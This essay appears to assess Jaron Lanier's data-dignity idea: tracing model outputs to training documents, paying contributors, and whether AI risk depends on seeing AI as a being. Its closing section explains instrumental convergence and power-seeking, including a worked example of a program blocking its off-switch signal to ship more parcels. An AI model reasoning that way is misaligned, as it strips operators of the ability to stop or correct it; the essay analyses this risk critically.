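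A positive score means the output would become less likely without the document. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the penalty.

For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, which it gives as its guess for anyone's height, and the penalty is half the square of the error. Trained on 100 people with an average height of 170 cm, it settles on 170. One of them is 200 cm tall, and that person's gradient is 170 − 200 = −30. For a new person of 180 cm the gradient is −10, and *H* is 1, so the influence is 300. Dividing by 100 gives a predicted rise of 3 in the penalty on the new person if the tall person is removed from the data. Recalculating the average without the tall person gives a rise of 3.08.

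The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached the exact bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, but engineers usually stop earlier, and the landscape has flat stretches and ridges. For a model with a billion adjustable numbers, *H* would also have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate *H*, and the accuracy of the result depends on how good the approximation is.

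Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations by controlling what the model could learn from. For example, they trained one model on the full data and another with every sentence like "There are few cars" removed, and kept the test questions that only the full model got right. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for this construction but only 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. For facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it was at most 35%.

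Some of these misses were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But for facts a model had learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, for example Paris without France. Anyone who paid the people who wrote those top sentences would pay many who never stated the fact. These were small models, and the approximations may do better or worse on large ones.

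Estimates of a document's influence also vary widely in how well they match the results of actual retraining. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.845 between estimated and actual effects for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.40 for the same model. The studies used different methods and tests. The 0.845 comes from replaying one training run with a passage missing, and the 0.40 from averaging over 50 runs with different random choices. It may be easier to estimate a document's effect in one run than its usual effect across runs.

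Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took 190 hours on cheaper chips to calculate influence, compared with 5,700 hours for training. Li and colleagues ran their method on a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 3.8 million examples from the later part of its training. In its least demanding setting, the method stored 334 gigabytes and scored 1,000 outputs in less than four minutes. At that rate, 3.2 billion documents would take about 300 terabytes, which a large company could afford, and about two days for each 1,000 outputs. But the company would first have to calculate a gradient for every document, which is a large part of the work of training the model. Li and colleagues have not tested their method on a full set of training data.

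Pictures, which Lanier often uses as examples, are also slow to trace. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports 16 to 32 hours of preparation on a graphics chip for one image generator and a sample of its training images, then one to three minutes for each query. That would be fast enough to settle a dispute over a picture, but too slow to label everything a popular service produces.

### When two people supply the same thing

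Even perfect retraining would give some contributors too little credit. Suppose that A and B supply the same material and C supplies something different. A model trained on A's work, B's work or both is worth 60, since the second copy adds nothing. A model trained on C's work alone is worth 20, and one trained on C's work plus A's, B's or both is worth 80.

Removing either A or B leaves the total value at 80, because the other has the same material. Removing C lowers it by 20. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives A and B zero credit and leaves 60 of the 80 unexplained, although their material accounts for most of the value.

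The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. The *Shapley value* lets the contributors join one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
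| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **20** |

The averages add up to 80, so the rule divides the whole value, and A and B share the credit for what they both supplied. For *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The right-hand bracket is the value *i* adds to *S*, where *v* is a group's value. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, where |*S*| is the size of *S*. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

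Lanier saw the problem of duplicates himself. He told Eagleman that for some outputs, a million people could fill the first place on the list interchangeably. If someone asks for a cat playing the banjo, the program has to take its cat from somewhere, but almost any cat on the internet would have done. He therefore wants a "fungibility measure" as well as an influence measure. In the example, a simple version would compare what each person is worth alone with what the group loses without them. A is worth 60 alone, but the group loses nothing without A, so A is entirely replaceable. C is worth 20 by both measures, so C is not replaceable at all.

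The Shapley value also has drawbacks. If A posts the same material again under a second name, the 60 splits three ways, so A gets 40 and B's share falls to 20. Somebody also has to choose what *v* measures, such as the probability of a sentence or the quality of a whole essay, and the shares depend on that choice.

The exact calculation also takes far more computation than leave-one-out retraining. Three contributors form seven groups, but thirty form more than a billion, and each group needs a model trained on its material alone. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu and colleagues mention two ways to make this practical. Data Shapley, from 2019, averages what an example adds to different subsets of the data, and researchers estimate this average by sampling. In-Run Data Shapley, from 2025, divides the credit within a single training run. Neither needs a separate model for every possible group, but both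 are less exact than the calculation in the table above.

Dividing credit among duplicates also requires finding them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When a single document stated each fact, a well-known method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found fewer than 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, a slower method, fell from 70% to 45%.

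Part of the cause is that a word the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient, even if that word states the fact. Averaging over the rest of the document then obscures whatever signal is left. Yu and colleagues changed the penalty to correct for certainty and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of correct documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Such a large gain from a small change suggests that today's low accuracy may not last. But their questions had one-word answers, and most of what people ask chatbots to write is much longer.

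### Influence spread over millions of documents

A list of twelve names is informative only if those twelve people account for a good part of the output. If influence is spread evenly over a million documents, the top twelve account for about a thousandth of one percent of it and rank highest largely by luck.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which influence on a model's output was spread across many documents. Researchers used influence functions to find the documents that made a small model write toxic text. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. These results count against Lanier's plan to turn off bad sources, at least if a source means a document.

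The researchers then worked at the level of single words, discouraging the model from learning short clusters of toxic ones. These clusters made up about 2% of all the tokens, and the model's toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. So Lanier's idea of turning off bad influences can work, but in this case the influence came from scattered phrases that did not belong to any one bad author.

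Lanier accepts that most contributors will not be credited. NAB Amplify reports that his system would not necessarily account for the billions of people who have made "ambient" contributions, though unions and other groups might bring more of them in later. Eagleman objected that even if a poem owes most to one John Smith, Smith got his ideas from the whole culture around him. Lanier replied that people should treat Smith as a source anyway, partly on faith, and called the result "rough justice". That is a fair answer, since copyright law does much the same, but it means the calculation alone cannot decide where credit stops. All these methods find documents, and somebody still has to decide which people to credit for each one.

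### Skills learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to trace a model's output to a person, because the model learns from its own attempts. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calculates influence scores for these attempts and uses them to filter out misleading ones. That may help engineers train a better model, but the scores would identify the model's own attempts, not the people behind its output.

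The scores are also easy to misread, because a method can seem to have found the cause of a behaviour when it has only found the training steps with the largest gradients. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small model and looked for the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, did more than four times as well as chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method designed for the job. One signal, from the words that triggered the behaviour, held up in all three runs.

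There are still people behind a skill learned this way, but identifying those whose writing the model first learned from would require tracing the successful attempts back to the original training data. This second estimate would add its own errors to those of the first.

### What a list of sources explains

Tracing can show whether an output would have been different without certain data. If a chatbot keeps repeating a strange claim and the trace leads to a handful of web pages, engineers can remove those pages from the training data, retrain a small model and see whether the claim disappears. They need to run that check because, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes, estimates of influence in large language models sometimes correspond only weakly to what happens when the data is changed.

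Tracing a model's output to its sources does not show what the model does with what it has learned. For example, Anthropic's model did not carry the one when it added 36 and 59. A perfect list of sources might still lead to school pages about carrying the one, without showing the method the model used. Similarly, knowing which stories influenced what a model says about being shut down would not show whether it would resist.

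Boran reports that Lanier thinks opening the box would also make hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, easier to deal with. This would work when the model has copied somebody's mistake. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that some of the influential sentences for a fact about a capital city were about another country's capital, or contained the words "capital of" but neither of the right names. If a model names the wrong capital, the trace may lead to many people who wrote true sentences.

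The bomb example has a similar weakness. A list of sources would expose a model that relied on a bomb-maker's manual, but perhaps not one that assembled the instructions from ordinary chemistry textbooks. It might also flag a harmless essay about Guy Fawkes. Checking the answer itself seems more direct, since dangerous instructions have to appear there for anyone to use them.

Lanier's comparison with scientific citations, which he made at Brown University, conflates two kinds of source. Matlin and colleagues distinguish data that shaped an output from sources that support it. A reader who wants to know whether an answer is true needs a reliable page that supports it, even if the model never saw that page. A page that shaped the answer may be wrong or about a different subject.

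Finally, the choice of method affects who appears on the list. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. A company that owed money to everyone on the list would have a reason to do so, and outsiders could not check its choice without access to the training data.

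## Could contributors be paid, as data dignity proposes?

Even with a perfect list of contributors, somebody would have to decide what each contribution is worth and then get the company to pay. Lanier was working on this about ten years before ChatGPT, when the data he had in mind was mostly what people typed, clicked and filmed on websites.

### From micropayments to data as labour

In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, Lanier argued that if watching someone produces data that helps a robot talk more naturally or a political campaign find its voters, whoever uses the data owes that person money. *The disruptive power of free* (2013), an excerpt from the book in Policy Options, proposed "a universal micropayment system" for these payments. Lanier feared that software would do to most jobs what it had already done to recorded music, which used to support a sizeable middle class and now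 mainly benefits the owners of the networks. He thought even heart surgeons were at risk, because robots might one day operate using what they had learned from surgeons' data, and nobody had decided whether to pay the surgeons for it.

In *The Future of Work*, Lanier suggested pricing a person's data by how much worse a translation, a robot or a city plan would be without it. This leave-one-out test gives nothing to two people who supplied the same data. People could then ask a high price if they cared about privacy, or a low one if they wanted to sell a lot. Each payment would be negligible, but he thought billions of them could add up to a basic income.

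Lanier and Weyl later put the idea into economists' terms with three colleagues in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018). They contrast two ways of thinking about data. If data is capital, it is a by-product of people's use of free services, and the company that collects it keeps the proceeds. If data is labour, it belongs to the people who produce it, and paying them encourages them to produce more and better data. They argue that companies now get poor data because they won't pay for it. Companies coax free labels out of people trying to log in to a website, or hire strangers who know little about the subject, instead of paying the people who know most.

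The paper attributes this partly to monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. One test for monopsony is how much less people work when pay falls. If a 10% pay cut loses a buyer only 5% of the work, the buyer has a strong incentive to cut pay. A study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, found that the amount people worked changed less than proportionally with pay. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues found a still weaker response among people who earned loyalty points for searching with Microsoft's Bing.

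The Bing result can also count against the proposal. People search because they want to find something, and most would do it without the points. If so, paying them might be fair but would not produce much more data.

The 2018 paper also complicates Lanier's conflict of interest. It argues that Google and Facebook depended most on free data, and that a company like Microsoft might even benefit if users came to see themselves as producers. It thanks Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for his encouragement, and Lanier told Inner Cosmos that Nadella came up with the name "data dignity". So although the proposal would cost Microsoft money, it might have cost its rivals more.

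### Five dollars a year

How much each contributor receives depends mostly on how many people share the money. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from a general chatbot and pays contributors 10% of it. All figures in this table are illustrative.

| Who gets paid | Revenue | 10% payout | People | Each gets per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who contributed, equally | $50 billion | $5 billion | 1 billion | $5 |
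| Only the million most influential | $50 billion | $5 billion | 1 million | $5,000 |
| Specialists behind a program that reads rare medical scans | $200 million | $20 million | 4,000 | $5,000 |

The medical program earns a tiny fraction of what the chatbot earns, but its specialists each get, on average, a thousand times as much as each of the chatbot's billion contributors. Payments would also vary among the specialists. If half of the $20 million went to the 100 people whose notes on scans mattered most, each would get $100,000, and the other 3,900 would get about $2,560 each.

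Lanier accepts that some payments would be tiny. He told Inner Cosmos that someone whose shoe turns up in a generated picture might earn less than a few nickels. He is more interested in work that doesn't exist yet. In his example, people in the future use a kind of biological printer, run by AI, to change their bodies so they can fly about in space, and the best contributors of data for the printer get rich. A photographer who posts another cat photo would earn nothing, so everyone would have a reason to try something new.

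But jobs for a few thousand specialists do not replace the jobs of millions of drivers or translators. Paying a million people $30,000 a year each would cost companies $30 billion a year. If they paid out 10% of their revenue, they would need $300 billion in revenue, six times that of the company in the table.

Lanier and Weyl were much more optimistic in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, their 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article. Gershon (2019) reports in *We All Work for Facebook* that they estimated many Americans would already earn $500 to $1,000 a year from their data. If AI grew to a tenth of the American economy, an average family of four could earn $20,000.

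That second figure assumes that contributors receive a very generous share. The American economy was worth about $20 trillion in 2018, so a tenth of it was $2 trillion. Paying $5,000 to each of 327 million people would take about $1.6 trillion, or roughly 80% of that. The economy has since grown to around $30 trillion, which lowers the share to a little under 60%. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues note that workers have traditionally received 60 to 70% of what companies earn, so the estimate makes sense if data contributors replace nearly all other employees, though it leaves little for engineers, chips and electricity.

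### Unions for data

An individual can't negotiate with Google over $5, so Lanier and Weyl want organisations called mediators of individual data to negotiate on people's behalf. Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* describes these as bigger than a person and smaller than a nation, somewhat like a union. Each would handle requests for its members' data and collect the payments.

According to the 2018 paper, such a union could strike by cutting off a company's access to its users' data, if the company could get that data only through the union. A strike might hold especially well on a social network, because users' friends would notice anyone who broke it. The union could also check the quality of its members' data and help them learn to produce data that sells for more. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl add that regulators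 should think about a "minimum data wage", though they leave open how one would work when people enjoy the "work".

A strike by contributors would hurt a social network more than a language model's owner. A feed quickly loses its value without new posts, but a model keeps what it has learned, and its owner can go on selling it while contributors withhold new work. The loss of new work would matter more to a company that needs this year's news or translations of this year's slang than to one whose model is learning mathematics from its own attempts. A strike also fails if others can supply the same thing, so the owners of a million interchangeable cat pictures have no bargaining power even if most of them join.

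These organisations could also become too powerful. In an article for ProMarket, Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner concede that ordinary unions brought rigidities and may have gained market power of their own. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes an imagined future in which the law gives members full control of their data coalition and lets them leave for another one, but members who switch can lose access to some online services. A coalition also needs to be large to put pressure on Google, and each member's vote counts for less as the coalition grows.

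### Why not a basic income?

Many people in the technology industry recommend a universal basic income, paid to everyone whether they work or not, in case AI takes most jobs. Lanier told Inner Cosmos that he doesn't want a future where everybody has to live on it "and be the same and feel useless".

Lanier has several reasons for preferring data payments to a basic income. The first is respect. In their 2018 blueprint, as quoted by News Holding The World (2023), Lanier and Weyl objected to talk of a future in which people are "treated as valueless and devoid of economic agency". Lanier also thinks such talk is factually wrong, because the machines still need people's data, and a government that pays people for being unnecessary is hiding their contribution. His third reason is that a basic income gives people no incentive to produce better data. According to the Foresight Institute's podcast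 notes, *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid*, he also considers a basic income unstable. A government can cut payments to people who have nothing to bargain with, but a company can also stop buying someone's data.

LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* supports Lanier on one point, arguing that technology leaders who promote a basic income leave the government to cover the social costs of automation while keeping the technology and the data for themselves.

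Supporters of a basic income would say Lanier has misdescribed it. An article on the website of the Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for one, points out that the payments usually come to at most $1,000 a month, which is too little to replace work. The group's president, Natalie Foster, compares the policy to a trampoline, because people with a guaranteed minimum income are freer to look for something better. Someone could receive a basic income and also sell their data.

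A basic income and data dignity would also reach different people. Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, but it would reach a lorry driver who lost his job to a self-driving lorry and has nothing unusual to teach a machine. Data dignity would pay him perhaps $5. Lanier told Inner Cosmos that society can't expect everybody to be creative or make creativity the measure of a person's worth. That means many people would need some other income. He seemed to accept this in an earlier talk at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where he said that if people can't be paid for what they contribute, society should admit it has given up on the market for those contributions and turn to something like a basic income.

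### What companies pay for now

The largest payment so far went to authors and publishers. Three authors sued Anthropic after it downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

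Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that, after lawyers' fees and other costs, about $1.378 billion remains for 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 each. A publisher that still holds the rights normally takes half, so the author gets about $1,560. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive around $21 million. Some law firms appealed in August over their fees, and a class member whose objection had failed also filed a notice of appeal, which could delay the payments.

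The settlement compensated for piracy and differs from data dignity in almost every respect. Each work on the list earns the same amount, regardless of how much it influenced a model's answers. Anthropic told the court that the pirated collections were not in the training data of any of its commercially released models, so by its own account it is not paying for anything those copies contributed to its products. The settlement covers only conduct up to August 2025 and gives authors no share of later revenue from the models. It also left out many pirated books because nobody had registered their copyright in the United States.

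The settlement does show that a determined administrator can find the people behind nearly half a million books. Notices reached rights holders for 99.5% of the listed works, and people claimed 91.3% of them. But the court set aside about $18 million for administration, or $41 for each claimed work. That is a small share of a $3,127 payment but more than eight times a $5 payment, so a micropayment system would have to run with almost no human help and almost no disputes.

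Companies also buy licences in advance. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 each if they let an AI company train on an older book for three years. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit keeps the money, but splitting it equally among the 73 million people who used the site every day in late 2023 would have given each of them only about 82 cents a year.

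ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's First Reasoning Model Arrives with a Provenance Pitch* (2026) reports that Microsoft launched seven models of its own in June 2026 and told corporate lawyers that it had trained the models on commercially licensed data. Microsoft's technical paper also mentions material from a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages. Presumably the people who wrote most of those pages received nothing. Customers will evidently pay for a model with reputable training data, but they are buying protection from lawsuits, which a company can provide without paying anyone who is unlikely to sue.

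Websites have begun to charge the programs that copy their pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, started testing a scheme called pay per crawl, in which a site sets a price that a program must pay to copy a page. The program pays per visit, so a page that changes a model's answers for years earns no more than one that engineers discard the next day. The money goes to the site's owner, who may not have written anything on it.

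Music has come closest to what Lanier wants. In September 2025 Stim, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, introduced a licence for companies that generate music with AI. The licence requires them to use software that estimates which songs influenced each new one, so that the writers of those songs can be paid royalties. Songwriters had an advantage over most other contributors, because societies like Stim have licensed music and divided the proceeds for about a century. Of existing organisations, these societies are the closest to the mediators in Lanier and Weyl's blueprint.

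Microsoft, Lanier's employer, has worked on the tracing. In March 2025, CCStartup's *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, reported that he was involved in a project there called "training-time provenance". Microsoft's internship advertisement, *Research Intern Training Time Provenance (Data Dignity)*, confirms that the project existed. The intern would train small language models in new ways that keep track of where the data came from. The advertisement refers applicants to Lanier's *New Yorker* essay for the idea behind the project but does not mention paying anyone.

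In May 2026, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier published *DataDignity*, a paper from Microsoft. They had AI models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, and trained nine language models on them. They then asked questions about the articles, some in disguised forms, and tried to identify the article behind each answer. Their best method put the right article in its top ten 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best standard search method. They present it as an aid for people who audit models. It is too unreliable for paying contributors, because it leaves the right article out of the top ten almost half the time.

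### What could go wrong

If a model's owner pays for data, people will manufacture data to get the money. Streaming services already have this problem. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician with fraudulently collecting more than $10 million in royalties. They allege that he used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and had automated accounts play them billions of times. Someone could similarly flood the web with machine-written articles to collect a share of a chatbot's revenue.

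Lanier's fungibility measure, which reduces payment for anything that others could have supplied, is a good defence against ordinary filler. The ten-thousandth article about how to boil an egg would earn nothing. But the measure would do badly against fabrication. Each fake encyclopedia article in the Microsoft experiment was the original source of its claims, because they were false and nobody else had written about them. A rule that rewards the least replaceable source would therefore pay a convincing liar more than an honest writer who repeats what is well known. The company would also have to pay people to check whether contributions were true before it paid for them.

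Paying people for their data could also weaken their privacy. The law professor Christopher Sprigman, quoted by The Good Men Project, expects the payments to be "crumbs", perhaps enough for an occasional beer. In return, he says, companies would get "the rhetoric of property". People can sell what they own, so a company could press them to sell their data outright and then use it however it liked. Lanier and Weyl's blueprint forbids permanent sales for this reason. Lanier would also let anyone who values privacy ask a high price, but that protects the rich better than the poor, who may not be able to turn down a low offer.

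People also can't sell data about themselves without giving away something about others. Someone who sells their genetic test results reveals part of their brother's genes, and a radiologist who sells notes on a scan also sells information about the patient. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that turning people's lives into a commodity is wrong mainly because it creates or worsens inequality between them, and that the answer is democratic control over data rather than more rights for individuals. Lanier's mediators are at least collective, but they would represent their members, and the data may also describe people who aren't members, such as the brother.

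Some contributors would also rather not have a wage. Gershon interviewed Mel Stanfill, who studies fans that write stories and make art about films and television programmes. Stanfill said that these fans often regard their work as a gift, and that a union of fans might ask for credit and the right to remix commercial work before it asked for money. When Universal Studios threatened fans who had promoted its film *Serenity*, they sent it an invoice for 28,000 hours of work, at more than $2.1 million, and said they did not expect to collect. For these fans, being named, as data dignity proposes, matters more than being paid.

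Finally, a duty to pay could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic could survive a bill for $1.5 billion, but a university or a new company could not. A flat licence fee due before a model earns anything would keep small competitors out, while a royalty of 10% of revenue would not, because a company with no revenue would owe nothing. Lanier's proposal is nearer to the royalty, though a small company would still have to buy or build the software that traces influence.

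### Would payment keep anyone sane?

Lanier originally connected payment to sanity through his criticism of advertising. In the talk *Data Dignity*, Lanier and Balwit (2020) blamed the poor quality of what people find online on the advertising that funds it. A service funded by advertising has to hold people's attention, and stirring up anger and vanity is an effective way to do that. If users paid for the service and the service paid them for their data, its owner would have less reason to provoke them.

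This argument is sensible for feeds, but it depends mostly on removing the advertisements. A social network that charged a subscription, dropped its advertisers and paid contributors nothing would lose the same motive. And subscriptions have not stopped chatbots from flattering their users, which Cheng and colleagues found makes people more eager to return. A company that charges a lonely customer every month has a strong incentive to make it hard to say goodbye.

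Payment could make things worse. YouTube has for many years shared advertising revenue with the people who make its videos, which gives them a reason to make whatever keeps people watching. In *The Future of Work*, Lanier wanted social networks to pay their popular contributors. He was more careful on Inner Cosmos, where he complained that going viral is like winning a lottery and said that payment should reward useful content. But how much good a contribution to a model does depends on what the model is for. If the revenue comes from people who have fallen in love with a chatbot, the largest payments will go to the writers whose love scenes keep those users paying.

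As I read it, the 2018 paper also outlines an indirect argument: people who feel technology has made them useless are more likely to turn to extreme politics, and some young people who spend their lives online become bullies or lose their self-respect.

Being paid for what they know might give such people a reason to feel part of the economy again. But $5 a year would not be enough, and the people who earned $5,000 would mostly be specialists whose skills were already in demand.

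Payment would do little for the people in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Data dignity's list of sources might have helped the man who tried to found a church, because he would have seen it while using the chatbot, whereas the payments would have gone to strangers. A company could show users the sources or pay the contributors without doing both.

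## Does the danger of misaligned AI depend on seeing AI as a being?

Even if the people behind a model were named and paid, it could still do something that none of them wanted. Lanier finds this worry unintelligible. If the worry depends on mistaking a program for a being, it should disappear when stated without mentioning beings. A 2014 debate that Lanier started provided that test.

### Teenagers, terrorists or a program

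Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* opened a discussion on the website Edge, prompted partly by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*. Lanier imagined teenagers or terrorists making so many killer drones that nobody could find them all, and then a program doing the same by taking over the 3-D printers. He asked whether it matters who or what is responsible, and answered that "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", meaning the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He added that, with enough drones, an utterly random process could be behind them.

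Lanier thought that people in technology talk about runaway programs to avoid an awkward political problem. If a device can do harm, society has to find a way to stop people from doing harm with it, and he thought nobody in the industry wanted to face the rules this would require.

At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He replied in a footnote to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

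His comparison is half right. Chimpanzees have hands and strong arms, but humans made spears and then rifles. Dolphins are clever but have nothing to grip with, and they do not rule the sea. An operator needs both cleverness and actuators, but a clever one can often get actuators it did not start with, as the program in Lanier's own story does when it takes over the printers.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also joined the discussion. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017), he wrote that the main worry is how good a system becomes at making decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He judged a decision by how well it serves the objective people gave the system, which may not match what they value.

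Lanier said that no algorithm was good enough to run the drones "for the time being". Russell opened his comment with an example of how unreliable such assurances can be. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Does it matter who sends the drones?

Nobody has run Lanier's experiment, so the answer has to come from reasoning. Suppose the drones are identical and only the operator changes.

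Most teenagers are afraid of prison, and their parents can take away the printer. Even terrorists who are ready to die usually have comrades, money and a cause to lose. A threat affects a program only if the program's calculations include it. The obvious threat is to switch the program off, but that might make hiding a better plan. The law can still deter someone who sets the program going on purpose, but if nobody intended the attacks, it can at most make owners more careful beforehand.

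Terrorists also have to find, train and trust each recruit, and any recruit may go to the police. One program can become a thousand if somebody, or the program itself, copies the file and finds the computers to run it. Deleting one copy leaves the others running. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on them all.

A program's main advantage would be directing thousands of drones at once rather than speed, since printing and flying drones would take it as long as they take a person. As an example of fast software, MIRI mentions trading programs that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital "faster than any human could react". That is an exaggeration, because Knight lost more than $400 million over about 45 minutes in 2012. Its staff had time to react but could not work out what was wrong. The case also slightly supports Lanier's view, since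 the software was faulty rather than clever and did its damage because it had permission to trade.

The operators differ most in how they respond to defences. Suppose a town hangs nets over 95 of its 100 streets. If a random process sends 100 drones, one to each street, five get through. An operator that detects which streets are open can send all 100 down those five. Teenagers could do this too, and a capable program might do it sooner and against subtler defences. So Lanier is wrong that a random process would be just as bad, and this is true whether or not the operator is a being.

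Lanier is right that society must control the device. A limit on explosives works against teenagers, terrorists and programs, and officials can enforce it without deciding whether a program has a mind. The same approach suits ordinary AI systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), does not believe that today's systems want to survive, but she warns that giving them access to a bank account could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

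Controlling a device is harder when everybody needs it. A program that can send messages and spend money can hire people to act for it, and no government can ban messaging, money or hiring. In such cases, somebody also has to examine whatever is choosing the actions.

### Misalignment without a mind

Russell's argument has three parts, and none of them mentions a mind:

1. A process selects actions by a score.
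2. The score leaves out something that people value.
3. The process is capable enough to find actions that raise the score at the expense of whatever it leaves out.

Suppose a program runs a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of paint a day, and it is scored only on how low it keeps costs. One method costs $100 a tonne and pours waste into a river, while a clean method costs $101. The program uses the dirty method for all 1,000 tonnes, which saves $1,000 a day, even though the people downstream might gladly pay $50,000 a day for a clean river. It would do the same to save one cent a tonne, because its score does not include the river.

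Russell made the more general point that when a score depends on only some of the things a system can change, the best solution will often push the rest to extreme values. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

Greater ability can make the problem worse. A program that can only adjust the temperature of the vats won't poison the river, but one that can also choose suppliers, chemicals and delivery times has far more ways to cut costs. Some of those ways will harm things that nobody thought to include in the score.

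Lanier could say that people wrote the score, forgot to account for the river, and should answer for the damage. He would be right, but seeing AI as a collaboration among people does not undo the damage or help anyone predict which method the program will select.

Polluting a river is far less harmful than causing extinction, though, and operators would normally notice the waste, stop the program and correct the score. The argument for catastrophe needs a further step, in which the system prevents them from doing so.

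### Why an off switch gets in the way

Bostrom and others argue that some things help with almost any goal, such as having more resources and avoiding interruption. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, explained it to Quanta Magazine in mental terms: a sufficiently intelligent agent "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve its goals. But the argument can also be made with arithmetic, without describing the AI as having a mind.

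Suppose a warehouse program compares plans by the number of parcels it can expect to ship. One plan would ship 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that the operators switch the program off before it ships any, so the expected number is 900. Another plan first blocks the signal from the switch, which takes as long as shipping 20 parcels, and then ships 980. The program selects the second plan. It would do the same if its goal were to print books or calculate digits of pi, because being switched off lowers the expected score for all these goals, and extra computers and money raise it.

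The designers can prevent this if they think of it, but the danger comes from the plans they did not think of. If the score subtracts 100 parcels for tampering with the switch, for example, the second plan drops to 880 and loses.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning. For example, a program's first move might either shut it down permanently or keep it running, after which it can settle into any of three other states. If nobody knows how the score ranks these four endings, each is equally likely to rank highest, so in three cases out of four the best first move is to avoid shutdown. With 99 other endings instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

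Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems rarely find the best possible policy, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good score. The equal odds in the example are therefore unrealistic, because they assume the score is chosen at random.

### Coffee, banks and fishing boats

Mitchell objects that people do not behave as the theory predicts. If someone asks you for a cup of coffee, she told Quanta Magazine, you do not start accumulating all the resources in the world and making sure that nobody can stop you. Russell has also used coffee to argue the opposite, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Both are right. Someone going to get coffee will step out of the path of a van, but will not try to gain control over everything that might get in the way.

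The philosopher David Thorstad makes the objection more precise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
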